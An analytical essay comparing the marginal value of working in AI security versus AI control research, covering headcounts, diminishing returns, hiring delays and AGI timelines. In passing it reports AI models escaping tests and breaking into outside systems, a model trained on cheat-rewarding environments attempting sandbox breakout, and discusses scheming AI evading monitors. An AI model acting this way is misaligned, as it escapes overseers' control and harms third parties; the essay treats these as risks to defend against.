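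gain from one more person ≈ w ÷ N

If N halves, the gain doubles.

The number w combines importance and tractability from 80,000 Hours' framework. Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, and doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. A doubling is then worth 100 units. Since a doubling raises ln(N) by 0.693, w is 100 ÷ 0.693, or about 144. With 40 people already in the field, the next one adds roughly 144 ÷ 40, or 3.6 units.

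Control has about 40 FTEs at established groups, and catastrophe-focused security has about 50, the middle of Chaver's estimate. If w is the same for both fields, the next control researcher adds w ÷ 40 and the next security specialist adds w ÷ 50, so the control researcher adds 1.25 times as much.

That difference is very small on the scale 80,000 Hours uses to score problems, where two points mean a factor of ten and these fields would be 0.2 points apart. 80,000 Hours also says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, so someone choosing between the two fields should care much more about which job they would do well than about this difference.

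Control may not have the lead. If each headcount could be wrong by a factor of two, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 1 in favour of control to about 3 to 1 in favour of security.

### Whom to count

If we count all security staff at AI companies, taking 2,000 as an illustrative total, the gain from one more security specialist falls to w ÷ 2,000. Control's lead rises to 50 to 1, even though the new specialist would do the same job in both calculations.

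The second calculation is wrong because it increases N without increasing w. Those 2,000 people also prevent a lot of ordinary crime, and doubling their number would add another 2,000 people, who could do far more to prevent the theft of a model than 50 could. Both are reasons for a larger w. 80,000 Hours warns about this mistake and advises people to use the same definition of a problem when assessing its scale and its neglectedness.

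One way to do this is to keep the narrow problem of preventing catastrophes and count part of the wider workforce's work towards it. The table assumes that 50 of the 2,000 people work on the narrow problem full-time, and varies the share of the other 1,950 people's work that counts towards it. All the shares are illustrative.

| Share of the other staff's work that counts | Effective security headcount | Control's lead at equal w |
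|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5% | 148 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 10% | 245 | 6.1 to 1 |
| 25% | 538 | 13 to 1 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 50 to 1 |

Nobody has measured this share. It is above zero, because everyday defences also hinder spies, but it is well below 100% for staff who reset passwords or prepare for audits.

The same adjustment should apply to control, since engineers who monitor a company's coding agents also contribute to it. If 500 engineers did such monitoring and 10% of their work counted toward control, its effective headcount would be 90, and its lead in the 10% row would fall from 6.1 to 2.7.

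80,000 Hours also suggests considering where staff and money are heading, since some problems will soon receive much more effort than others. The developers' new spending on monitoring is a reason to expect the practical side of control to grow quickly, so today's headcount is a poor guide to how crowded that work will be in a few years.

### Fifty-fifty, or eight to one?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of w for security compared with control. The nearest thing is a disagreement about how to divide researchers between control and alignment.

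In his 2024 post, *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu says people should move between alignment and control until one more unit of research in either would reduce the chance of disaster equally. He guessed that this point was close to a 50/50 split among his readers. He told alignment researchers that they probably had about a 45% chance of doing better in control.

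In the notation above, the gains are equal when each field's headcount is proportional to its w. A 50/50 split therefore implies that Xu gave control and alignment about the same w. His main reason was tractability. Control researchers can construct a plausible scenario, assume a level of AI capability and test a safeguard against it, without first settling what counts as deception or how likely it is.

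One commenter replied that Xu had called control tractable and neglected but hadn't shown that it was important. On this view, projects have bottlenecks, and work that doesn't relieve one is almost useless. A thousand people with a low chance of solving a major bottleneck would do more good than a thousand making steady progress on something else. If control isn't a bottleneck, its w is near zero, and one more person does little good there even though the field is small.

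Xu answered that the next piece of work should be judged by how much it changes the outcome, which can be a lot even for a modest problem. He also doubted that anyone could reliably identify the bottleneck in advance. He thought so little control research existed that doing more would help reveal the bottlenecks. This is a good argument for a field's early experiments, but it weakens as results accumulate.

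Another commenter questioned whether the split made sense, because interpretability, anomaly detection and AI systems that criticise other AI systems' work can all serve either purpose. A third agreed and suggested classifying the reasons for feeling safe instead of the research. The two reasons would be that the AI could not do serious harm without being caught, or that it would not try. This commenter guessed that about 20% of all AI safety work should be designed for "black-box" control, which relies on watching and restricting what an AI does without examining its internals. That share of the July 2026 essay's 750 FTEs at established groups would be 150 FTEs, compared with the 40 that the essay estimates for control of every kind.

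The July essay comes to the opposite conclusion from Xu. It estimates that established groups have about 180 FTEs in alignment and 40 in control, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Its wider count gives 300 and 100, or 3 to 1. Its argument can be reconstructed from a starting ratio of about 4 to 1:

1. If the two fields had the same w, one more person in control would do four times as much good as one more in alignment.
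2. The author expects control to run out of good ideas about twice as fast, so that advantage falls from four to two.
3. The author judges control about four times less impactful for other reasons, so one more person there does half as much good as one more in alignment.
4. To make the gains equal, alignment's share has to double relative to control's, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1.

If control stayed at 40 FTEs, that would mean about 320 in alignment, or 140 more than now. The author would move them from other safety research, such as interpretability, rather than from control. The recommended change is a factor of two, and the author doesn't consider being off by that much a serious mistake.

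The fourfold penalty depends on what the essay calls the control window, the range of AI capability in which a system could take over if control research had not produced extra safeguards. To show why this window might be narrow, the author invents a scale on which an AI needs 200 points to take over with no control research and 225 with basic control measures. Any further safeguard has to work against an AI of more than 225 points that is looking for a way around it. Alignment researchers face difficult data and training methods, but the author thinks these get harder more slowly than a hostile AI gets cleverer.

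Commenters proposed lower ratios. One thought alignment should have three or four times as many people as control, partly because AI companies already want to improve alignment for commercial reasons. That commenter said outsiders should heavily discount work the companies will do anyway, and the author admitted leaving this out. The author calculated that if the companies' own ratio were 16 to 1, people outside them should aim for about 5 to 1. Another commenter preferred two or three to one. A monitor might reduce the share of difficult tasks on which a flawed model cheats from 10% to 2%, which would be useful long before any AI could take over.

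Another objection was that the essay starts the window too late. An AI too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research or run copies of itself without permission, and catching it then could make later systems safer. If so, control has a larger w than the essay gives it.

The rule about equalising gains applies to any two fields, including security and control. But Xu's 50/50 and the essay's 8 to 1 can't be applied to that pair, because both compare control with alignment and neither includes an estimate for protecting models from theft.

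The reasons behind them apply only partly to security work. A foreign intelligence service doesn't become harder to stop because a developer has trained a more capable model, although it may have better AI tools of its own by then. The control window therefore matters little for theft by people. It matters more for rogue deployments, where security engineers and control researchers face the same opponent. The penalty for running out of ideas may also be smaller in security, where companies often need someone to build a known defence. The discount for work that companies would do anyway applies directly, and is probably largest for everyday security.

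Informed people looking at the same two fields at roughly the same stage put the right ratio anywhere between 1:1 and 8:1. If judgements of w for security and control vary as much, a 1.25:1 difference in headcount can't settle which field needs the next person more.

### Do returns follow a logarithm?

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours should treat diminishing returns as a hypothesis instead of building them into its definition of progress. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) notes that multiplying the three factors gives expected value only under idealised definitions. He also argues that diminishing returns curves differ in scale and shape, so the number of people in a field doesn't directly show how much the next person will achieve.

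The argument for logarithmic returns comes from Cotton-Barratt, who formalised the framework. A field might have many separate problems, of which ten take about a month each, ten take about ten months and ten take about a hundred, with the harder ones no more valuable on average. If researchers start with the easiest, each batch of ten takes ten times as long as the one before and produces the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic. The argument still holds if researchers don't follow that order exactly, but it fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the rest.

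Some evidence fits the rule. Cotton-Barratt points to new drugs in the United States, where approvals have followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources going into research grew exponentially. But he expects the rule to break down at the start and end of a field, and control is near its start. He cites a paper in which Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. Wagner-Döbler found that the first number grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields and with its square root in new ones, though the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

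Square-root returns still diminish, but more slowly. The gain from one more person is proportional to 1 ÷ √N, so being small is less of an advantage. Control's lead over a security field of 50 people falls from a factor of 1.25 to 1.12, and its lead over one of 2,000 falls from a factor of 50 to about 7.

In a very small field, one more person may even do more good as the field grows. *A cause can be too neglected* argues that the first people in a new field have to set it up without existing knowledge to learn from or experienced colleagues, and have to persuade funders that the problem exists. Its examples are animal welfare problems that almost nobody works on. A reply to that post adds that the answer depends on how much someone plans to invest. One recruit may spend a year on set-up and achieve little else, while a donor who funds ten people can get past that stage.

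Control researchers have already done much of this groundwork, since the field has research groups, mentors and a recognised set of experiments. Work on some security problems is less developed. A lone engineer who chose to work on rogue deployments, for example, would have at most a handful of people to learn from.

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) used databases of authors and papers to study several fields. It found that some fields produced more new publications per new author as they grew, while others produced fewer. A small field could therefore follow either pattern.

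The size of a newcomer's team may matter more than the size of the field. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) uses ratings from Britain's 2008 assessment of university research. It argues that much of a group's strength comes from conversations between pairs of colleagues, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Five people make 10 pairs, and ten people make 45. Research quality per person should therefore rise with group size until a group is too large for everyone to work together.

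In applied mathematics, quality rose steeply with group size up to about 12 or 13 people and more slowly after that. Kenna and Berche define a group's critical mass as half the size at this turning point, and find that new staff add most to groups between those two sizes. In computer science, turning points of 11, 33 and 49 people fitted the data about equally well, giving critical masses of about 6, 16 and 25.

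Control's 40 or so FTEs work in at least five organisations, so the average team has at most eight. That is above the lowest of the three critical masses and below the other two. One more person in such a team could make the others more productive. Someone who started a new team of one would add the same headcount but do less for the field.

This evidence is indirect. The ratings covered university departments, and Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they found no clear pattern there. Good groups may also grow because they are good. Kenna and Berche reply that quality would then keep rising with size, without a turning point, but they accept that good groups probably do grow for this reason to some extent.

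### What if security is only as strong as its weakest point?

Security has a further problem, because an attacker chooses where to attack. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) describes a "weakest target" game in which the attacker always breaks into the least defended target and leaves the others alone. Suppose someone trying to steal an AI model could hack in remotely, bribe an employee, steal hardware, tamper with a supplier's software or trick a researcher into revealing a password, and that it takes ten people to close each route. A team of 30 closes three routes, and the thief uses one of the other two. In this extreme case, adding people has no benefit until the fiftieth, who makes the company secure.

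The same problem can arise between companies. If five developers have similar models and four are well protected, a state that wants to steal one will target the fifth. Hiring another expert at the best-defended company would do little to stop the theft.

Deterrence can also have a threshold. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational attacker who gives up when the most effort worth making would produce, on average, less than one successful break-in. Suppose a stolen model is worth $500 million to a criminal gang and each attempt costs $1 million. The gang can't justify more than 500 attempts, which would produce one success on average if each had a 0.2% chance of succeeding. If the chance is any lower, the gang should expect to lose money. Cutting the chance from 2% to 0.4% therefore wouldn't deter the gang, but cutting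 it to slightly below 0.2% would. A state may not give up so easily, since it may value the model for military reasons that are hard to price.

In another model, a small security effort can be wasted on the hardest problems. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) discusses a formula in which the chance of a breach falls as a company spends more. One particular amount of spending reduces a chance of v to v², so a 50% chance becomes 25%, but a 98% chance only becomes 96%. If the most capable states can already steal almost any AI model, the first few specialists hired to stop them may barely reduce the risk, while the same people could do a lot against weaker attackers. The formula is convenient, though, and nobody has measured whether it describes AI companies.

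*Defense in Depth* (2019) offers a more encouraging model, in which a defender puts several barriers on the same route and can choose between having more barriers and making each one stronger. If each barrier independently stops half of the attempts that reach it, three barriers let through 12.5% of attempts and six let through 1.6%. The first three therefore stop almost 90% of the attempts that all six would stop. Additional barriers have ordinary diminishing returns, so a half-staffed defence is well worth having.

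An attacker can take several routes into a real company, each with several barriers, so a small team will usually do better by putting a basic barrier on every route than by making one route almost impassable. This structure makes security less all-or-nothing than the weakest-target game implies, but some routes may remain open however many barriers the team builds on the others.

Control has the same problem, because a hostile AI would also look for the weakest point. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from tests that the company was running without its usual monitors. The main difference is how far one person's work can spread. A control researcher can publish a better way to test monitors that every developer can use, whereas an engineer who closes a gap in one company's network protects only that company. Security research can also spread this way, as RAND's report on model weights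 did. The weakest-point objection is therefore more serious for someone doing security operations at one company than for someone writing a standard that every company can adopt.

### Which field matters more, and which is easier?

Once the headcounts are similar, the choice depends mostly on w. The best argument for security is that many of its techniques already exist. Chaver adds two other arguments. The work on her shortlist depends less than interpretability does on how today's AI systems are built, so it should remain useful if a different kind of AI replaces large language models. Much of it also protects against several kinds of attacker at once, including states, terrorists and rogue AI.

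Existing techniques don't make the hardest security problems tractable. Chaver acknowledges that security may cost too much and that attackers can persuade people to let them in. Much of what companies still need for SL5 is difficult because ordinary methods aren't enough. The argument that security work is highly tractable is strongest for SL2 and SL3, where companies have their own reasons to pay for it.

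Control has fewer established methods, but researchers can at least test what they build by attacking it. Commenters on the July essay disagreed about how much such tests reveal. A real scheming AI might use a strategy that no tester thought of, or operate in a computing environment very different from the mock one. One commenter answered that a company could run the same tests in its real systems when the danger arrived, so researchers should prepare the tests in advance.

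Both fields might fail against AI far more capable than people. Chaver lists this as a reasonable argument for working only on alignment. A supporter of control who replied to Xu expected control to be breaking down by the time AI systems were slightly more intelligent than any human, unless control turned out to be easy or developers did it very well. The supporter hoped that, before then, controlled AI systems could help build trustworthy successors.

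If safeguards from both fields fail at the same level of capability, this lowers both values of w by a similar proportion and leaves the choice between them unchanged. If one field's safeguards last longer, the choice changes. Defences against human thieves are useful as soon as a model is worth stealing, even if the model is obedient. Control against a scheming AI is most valuable from when systems can scheme effectively until they can beat any safeguard. Someone choosing between the fields should give control a lower w if they expect that period to be short, and a higher w if they expect most of the important alignment research to happen during it.

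Success in either field could also do harm. Chaver warns that tighter security might concentrate power because the company or government with the best model could keep it from everyone else. It might even encourage a rival to attack before falling too far behind. If better security prevents 10 units of harm from theft but causes 4 units through these other risks, its true w is 40% lower than an estimate based on theft alone.

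One critic of Xu raised a similar worry about control. If companies can use untrustworthy AI safely, AI becomes more profitable, the race to build it speeds up and a pause becomes harder to arrange. A supporter replied that the control research worth adding was unlikely to have much commercial use. Companies now pay for general monitoring tools, so that reply is less convincing for them, but it still applies to research on AI that hides its intentions.

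Control could also prevent small failures that would have persuaded people to take larger risks seriously. This has some support from 2026, when it took real break-ins to make OpenAI extend its monitoring. But nobody can ensure that failures stay small, and an AI that wanted to take over would have good reason to avoid giving a warning.

The two values of w also depend on each other. A developer's control measures don't protect anyone from a stolen copy that the thief runs without them, and strong defences against thieves don't help if the developer loses control of its own AI. Suppose there is a 40% chance that security holds and an independent 80% chance that control does. The chance that both hold is 32%. Raising the chance for security by ten percentage points brings this to 40%, while doing the same for control brings it only to 36%. With the starting figures reversed, improving control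 would help more. In this example the next person should go to whichever defence is more likely to fail, even if more people already work on it.

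## How do hiring and training delays change the comparison if powerful AI comes soon?

If powerful AI is less than about two years away, the most valuable recruits are experienced people who can start quickly on short projects, and both fields have work for them. Beginners would mostly finish training too late to help, and designers of secure hardware would mostly finish their designs too late. With ten years to prepare, these differences in timing would hardly matter, and the choice between AI security work and AI control research would depend mainly on how important and tractable each is.

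### Two kinds of delay

Hiring lag is the time from deciding to add a person until they do useful work, including search, training and settling in. Project lead time is the time from starting a piece of work until somebody uses the result. A company might hire a hardware engineer within six months, then wait three years for the secure data centre she is designing. A beginner in control research might need two years of training before running an experiment that takes a few months.

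A simple model combines the two delays. Let T be the number of months until the critical period, when AI systems become powerful enough for the risks to be acute. A result is then useful for:

useful life = T − hiring lag − project lead time

If the answer is negative, the useful life is zero. The table applies this to four kinds of recruit, with illustrative delays.

| Recruit | Hiring lag + lead time (months) | Useful life if T = 18 | Useful life if T = 48 | Useful life if T = 120 |
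|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer, software project | 6 + 6 | 6 | 36 | 108 |
| Security engineer, hardware project | 6 + 36 | 0 | 6 | 78 |
| Machine-learning engineer moving into control | 9 + 6 | 3 | 33 | 105 |
| Newcomer trained for control | 24 + 6 | 0 | 18 | 90 |

Useful life differs most within each field. When T is 48 or 120 months, the hardware project has 30 months less useful life than the software project, and the newcomer to control has 15 months less than the machine-learning engineer. The fastest recruits in the two fields are only three months apart.

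Those three months matter a great deal if powerful AI comes soon. If it arrives in 18 months, the software security project is useful for twice as long as the control project. If it arrives in 48 months, the security project is useful for 9% longer, and if it arrives in 120 months, 3% longer.

This can reverse control's small lead in the headcount comparison, which was about 1.25 to 1 for each extra person if both fields are equally valuable. If powerful AI comes in 18 months, a new person has time for 6 months of work in security or 3 in control. Multiplying control's 3 months by 1.25 gives 3.75, so security leads by 1.6 to 1. The two fields are level at 27 months, and control leads by about 1.15 to 1 at 48 months. The inputs are far too rough to base a career choice on these ratios, but the ratios show that a few months of hiring lag can matter as much as the difference in headcount.

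The model counts only one result per person, so it overrates people who take a long time to train. A recruit goes through the hiring lag once but the lead time on every project. If each person starts a new project as soon as the last one ends, and we add up the useful lives of everything they finish within 48 months, the software engineer gets 126 months, the machine-learning engineer 108, the newcomer 36 and the hardware engineer 6. The newcomer's total is less than a third of the software engineer's, compared with half when each finished only one project.

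It also treats every month of use as equally valuable, which may be wrong for a defence against a single catastrophe. A safeguard ready the day before a hostile AI first tries to escape could be worth almost as much as one running for years. If all that matters is finishing in time, the software engineer and the machine-learning engineer do equally well at 18 months, and all four recruits succeed at 48 months.

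### How soon could the critical period come?

The start of the critical period is uncertain and depends partly on which milestone marks it. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research gave 2027 as his median date for an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss of capability. His timeline broadly follows one that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had defended for years.

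By 2029 in Hobbhahn's timeline, AI can fully automate more than 95% of the tasks that were economically valuable in 2024. He thought an AI able to replace top researchers might arrive even before 2027, but he understood why others expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later, for example because a hardware shortage might limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

The earlier milestone, replacing top researchers, is more relevant here. An AI that could replace a company's best researchers could also sabotage their work and would be well worth stealing, even if it were mediocre at other jobs, such as law. Counting from December 2026, the end of 2027 is a T of about 12 months, at which every useful life in the table is zero. A T of 18 months corresponds to the middle of 2028, 48 months to the end of 2030, and 120 months to the end of 2036.

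Anyone unsure of the date can calculate the useful life for each possible date and then average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose someone gives 18 months a 60% chance, 48 months a 30% chance and 120 months a 10% chance. The hardware project takes 42 months, so it would be useful for 0, 6 or 78 months, and its expected useful life is 9.6 months. The expected useful life is 14.4 months for the newcomer, 22.2 for the machine-learning engineer and 25.2 for the software engineer. Using only the average T, about 37 months, would make the hardware project look worthless.

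More than 60% of the newcomer's expected value comes from the 10% chance that powerful AI is ten years away. So there is a reason to train some beginners even if powerful AI will probably arrive too soon for them to help. The newcomer and the hardware engineer each have a 40% chance of finishing in time, so they rank equally if only the deadline matters.

### How long hiring takes

Six months may be too short an estimate for hiring the security engineers in greatest demand. A 2026 SANS Institute survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters found that 55% of senior hires took six months or longer. Posts for people with at least 15 years' experience were the hardest to fill, at 27%, compared with 4% for entry-level posts. Catastrophe-focused security mostly needs senior people.

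ISACA (2025), a professional association for people who work in IT security and audit, found little difference in hiring time by seniority. In its survey, 38% of respondents said filling an entry-level post took three to six months, and 39% said the same of other posts. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because ISACA's "other posts" include many that SANS wouldn't call senior.

Both surveys measure hiring time, but a new employee also needs time to learn the company's systems. If hiring a senior engineer takes six months and learning the systems takes an assumed three months more, the total delay is nine months. This matches the table's figure for a machine-learning engineer moving into control, so the software engineer no longer has an advantage at 18 months.

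Zorz reports a fall in American job adverts, which might shorten some searches. Employers have also become less strict about experience. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* reports that in ISACA's 2026 survey of 1,800 people, 62% said they consider previous cybersecurity work when judging a candidate, down from 73% in 2024. But less experienced hires need more training, so the total delay may not fall.

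The same survey suggests that even experienced recruits will have things to learn. Information Age reports that 64% of respondents hadn't run any AI-related incident response exercises. An engineer from such an organisation may know how to contain a hacker but never have practised shutting down a misbehaving AI agent.

Some jobs also require a security clearance. If vetting took an illustrative six months and the engineer couldn't do useful work until it ended, the software project would take 18 months from the decision to hire. If T were also 18 months, no time would be left. Someone who already has a clearance avoids this delay, which is one reason employers who need to move quickly are so keen to hire people from national security.

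None of these surveys covers control researchers. The table's nine months for a machine-learning engineer includes time for a search and for learning to design control experiments. An engineer who already does safety research at an AI company could need much less time.

The 24 months assumed for a newcomer may be too pessimistic. A MATS fellowship with its usual extension takes roughly 8 to 14 months, and fellows do real research during that time. Suppose someone waits four months for a place and produces a useful result at the end of a six-month extension. That takes about a year and leaves six months of useful life at a T of 18, the same as for the software engineer in the table.

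But few beginners produce something on their first attempt that a company adopts. Fellows also need guidance from senior researchers, who are already in short supply. When time is short, teaching can take hours away from more urgent work, such as building a safeguard that could be ready in a month.

### How long the work takes

Recent work at Anthropic suggests that a company can finish software projects in much less than six months when it treats them as urgent. Anthropic reported break-ins by its models, and a month later, by 31 August 2026, it had built and was running the classifier that blocks their attempts to escape a test. During that month, it also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated computers.

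Research can be quick too. By the same date, Anthropic had trained a large model on 80 flawed environments, most or all of which rewarded cheating, and tested it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This was alignment research, but control experiments use similar methods and should take about as long.

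These cases are unusually favourable because Anthropic already had the staff, computers and training environments, and its managers wanted quick results. A small nonprofit might have to apply for a grant and negotiate access to a model before it could start.

Testing also adds time. Hobbhahn guesses that building good tests for monitoring and control takes at least as much work as developing the methods. If a machine-learning engineer takes six months to build a monitor and another six to test it properly, the total delay in the table rises from 15 months to 21, which is too late if T is 18. Without the tests, the company wouldn't know whether the monitor worked.

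Hardware is slower because people have to design, make and install it, so the SL5 Task Force began preparing early. Hobbhahn thought AI companies probably couldn't implement all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years. He warned that some defences companies will need when they automate their own research may take several years to develop, so they will exist only if someone starts before they seem necessary.

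Some improvements to physical infrastructure are much faster. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. A company can separate existing machines from the rest of its network without waiting for a new kind of chip. If such a project took 12 months (an illustrative figure) after a six-month hiring lag, it would be useful for 30 months at a T of 48, five times as long as the hardware project in the table.

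The 36-month lead time is therefore reasonable for a new facility or a new chip, but too long for hardware security in general. A hardware engineer who expects powerful AI soon could still help by securing equipment the company already owns.

### Moving staff who already work there

An AI company can avoid most of the hiring lag by reassigning its own employees. In an effort that began in early April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training new models to working on safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set strict conditions for each team to meet before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer.

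If each of the 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, they did about 37 person-years of work, or three quarters of what the roughly 50 FTEs in catastrophe-focused security do in a year. But much of the engineers' work was probably ordinary security work, and some concerned reliability and privacy.

In the model, if an engineer already on staff needs one month to change jobs and six months to finish a project, the work is useful for 11 months when T is 18 months, compared with 6 months for an outside recruit's work. The one-month and six-month figures are illustrative, but the advantage is real because the engineer already has an account, a laptop and colleagues, and knows which old systems are risky to switch off.

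Product engineers are well suited to some of the jobs on Anthropic's list, such as retiring outdated infrastructure and making internal services verify each other's identity. They can close a known gap in a few weeks. But they can't replace people who know how intelligence agencies attack, because they may not recognise an unusual attack that someone from national security would spot immediately.

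Anthropic later said that the April effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, which is where its models broke into other people's systems. Moving 150 people quickly is a good way to fix problems that managers have already identified, but it doesn't help much with problems that nobody has noticed, which specialists and outside researchers are most likely to find.

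Anthropic has since moved more people. Mathur reports that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. Many of these people probably have the machine-learning skills that control research needs, so moving staff quickly can help control research as well as security.

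According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei thinks other companies are finding problems on a similar scale. The total doesn't show how many of these issues were serious, but it suggests that a company can keep many engineers busy with repairs that take days or weeks. This kind of work remains useful on the shortest timelines.

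Unlike hiring, redeploying staff requires a company to give up other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the resulting setbacks to model launches as "costly delays". Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it now has investors who may want those engineers back on products. Safety staff hired by outside organisations are less exposed to that pressure.

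### A plan for a company with no time

Hobbhahn wrote his plan for a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumed researchers would make no major alignment breakthroughs before then, so the company would have to use improved versions of the tools it already had.

He set two minimum requirements. First, when an AI can replace a top researcher, its weights need protection at SL4 or higher. Otherwise someone could steal the model, or it could copy itself out of the company, and nobody could be sure that any other safeguard was still in use. Second, if the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is scheming, the company has to detect the scheming or stop it from succeeding.

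His plan therefore puts security and control in the first of its two layers, along with tests of AI systems and research on how scheming develops. The second layer includes interpretability and other basic research, which he thinks is too risky to depend on when time is so short. He would still fund this research, but he wants more of it applied to problems that companies will soon face.

The plan requires a lot of people. Hobbhahn wants every AI company to have a full team working only on building and maintaining monitors. He also wants about 100 times as much control work of the kind Redwood Research does, with AI companies applying it to their most advanced systems.

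He probably didn't mean the 100 literally, but the literal figure shows how little recruitment can achieve in the time. McAleese counted ten technical staff at Redwood, so 100 times as much work would need about 1,000 people, or 25 times as many as now work in control's established groups. The field would take more than 14 years to get there if it grew by 25% a year, and between four and five if it doubled every year. If the work had to be done within two years, most of it would have to come from AI systems or from people whom AI companies reassign.

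Security teams also have to choose what to leave out. Hobbhahn says that setting the right priorities is the main challenge on short timelines, but that he isn't a security expert and would welcome a strategy from someone who is. He advises aiming for SL4, which is a demanding start because keeping out state hacking groups takes more than clearing a backlog of simple repairs.

One commenter objected that the plan assumes governments won't act in time, and wanted people to prepare detailed proposals for officials to use if they suddenly became more concerned. A plan that treats every delay as fixed would overlook that a government could extend T by slowing AI development or shorten some delays by prioritizing clearances and construction.

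Another commenter doubted that every part of the first layer was essential. The commenter found it hard to believe that leaving out a second kind of control would very likely lead to catastrophe if a company could read its model's reasoning and monitored it carefully. If the commenter is right, the first good monitoring team might provide most of the benefit, and the next few people might do more good in security.

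### Do short timelines favour control?

A 2026 essay by a specialist in software vulnerabilities and infrastructure security argues that security priorities depend on how soon AGI arrives. The author compares how fast new kinds of AI failure appear with how fast researchers can fix them. If AGI is six months away, failures appear faster than fixes and a company may build a misaligned AI by accident, so it should concentrate on containing its own systems. If AGI is two or more years away, researchers may catch up with accidental failures, but hostile states have time to learn how to sabotage models, so security against people becomes more important.

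The model gives the opposite result. With the delays in the table, the software security engineer's advantage over the machine-learning engineer is greatest at 18 months and almost gone at 120. Both the essay and the model could be right, because the essay is about which danger is greater and the model is about who can help in time. For control to be the better choice at 18 months, a month of protection from the control project would have to be worth more than twice as much as a month from the security project. At 24 months it would have to be worth a third more, and at 48 months 9% more.

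The essay doesn't estimate how much the balance of danger changes, so it can't show whether control meets those thresholds. Its author calls the argument cautious and based on intuition, and would reconsider it if it turned out that more capable models don't fail in more new ways, that alignment can't fix some of the failures, or that attackers can't exploit the extra time.

The jobs the essay recommends remove much of the disagreement. For the six-month case, it suggests keeping offline backups of models, building isolated environments that treat capable agents as hostile, and improving incident detection and response. These protect against a misaligned AI, so they count as control in a broad sense, but an experienced security engineer could do most of them. On short timelines, the best recruit may be a security engineer who works on containing AI.

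But almost nobody hired today would help in the six-month case. Every useful life in the table would be zero, as would the useful life of a reassigned engineer who needs one month to move and six to finish a project. An engineer who could move in one month and finish in another, as Anthropic did with its classifier, would have four months left. The essay's advice for that case is therefore useful mainly to companies that already employ the right people.

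The essay is less convincing about theft, because a state doesn't need years of practice with AI to want a copy of a valuable model. It accepts that capable attackers might steal a model's weights for economic reasons even if AGI were six months away, and says only that they would be less likely to tamper with a model's goals. Hobbhahn treats theft as a central danger on short timelines. Anthropic's conclusion in April 2026 that its Mythos model was already attractive to well-resourced attackers supports his view.

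For longer timelines, the essay recommends securing hardware and software supply chains and training more defenders through fellowships and apprenticeships. The model supports this only if "longer" means well over two years, because on a 24-month timeline the table's hardware project and newly trained control researcher both come too late.

People also have some control over the date. The essay suggests that technology for verifying what AI companies are doing could help them agree to slow down. If T is 18 months, a three-month delay, the most that Hobbhahn's imagined company would accept, would extend the control project's useful life from three months to six and the software security project's from six to nine. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would add half as much if it delayed the critical period for everyone. But a competitor could reach that period first, because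 Amodei says, according to Mathur, that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

Waiting for better forecasts before starting the slow projects would be a mistake. Suppose the critical period is 48 months away, but a donor waits a year to learn this. A software security project started after the wait would still be useful for 24 months. The hardware project would have been useful for six months if the donor had funded it immediately, but after the wait it would finish six months late.

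## Will AI systems make up for the shortage of people?

AI systems already do some of the scarce work in both fields, but people still have to check most of that work. In security, AI finds software flaws faster than engineers can fix them, so for now it has increased the demand for labour. In safety research, AI agents can beat human researchers on some problems with a clear score. Control researchers also have to judge whether they can trust the AI doing the work, and they can't rely on the same AI to make that judgment.

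### What happened at Firefox

80,000 Hours says the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Claude Mythos Preview than in the previous year. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) supports this, reporting 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives the 2025 average as 21.5 a month, or about 258 for the year.

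Mythos found about 308 of the 423 bugs, more than Mozilla's team fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla credits it with 271 bugs fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, roughly a third with Mythos, a third with other AI models and a third with older techniques.

Mozilla's engineers built software around the model that let it write and run a test for each suspected flaw and drop the ones it couldn't reproduce. Engineers still had to help decide where to look, write and review the patches, and manage each release. More than 100 people contributed code. Few projects could match that, because many open-source teams are small and have limited security staff, as Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) points out.

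Earlier human work also limited what the AI could break. Security researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's protected environment that all relied on the same kind of tampering. Mozilla changed the browser's design to prevent that tampering by default, instead of patching each escape separately. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI tried this route many times and failed.

### Why finding more flaws creates more work

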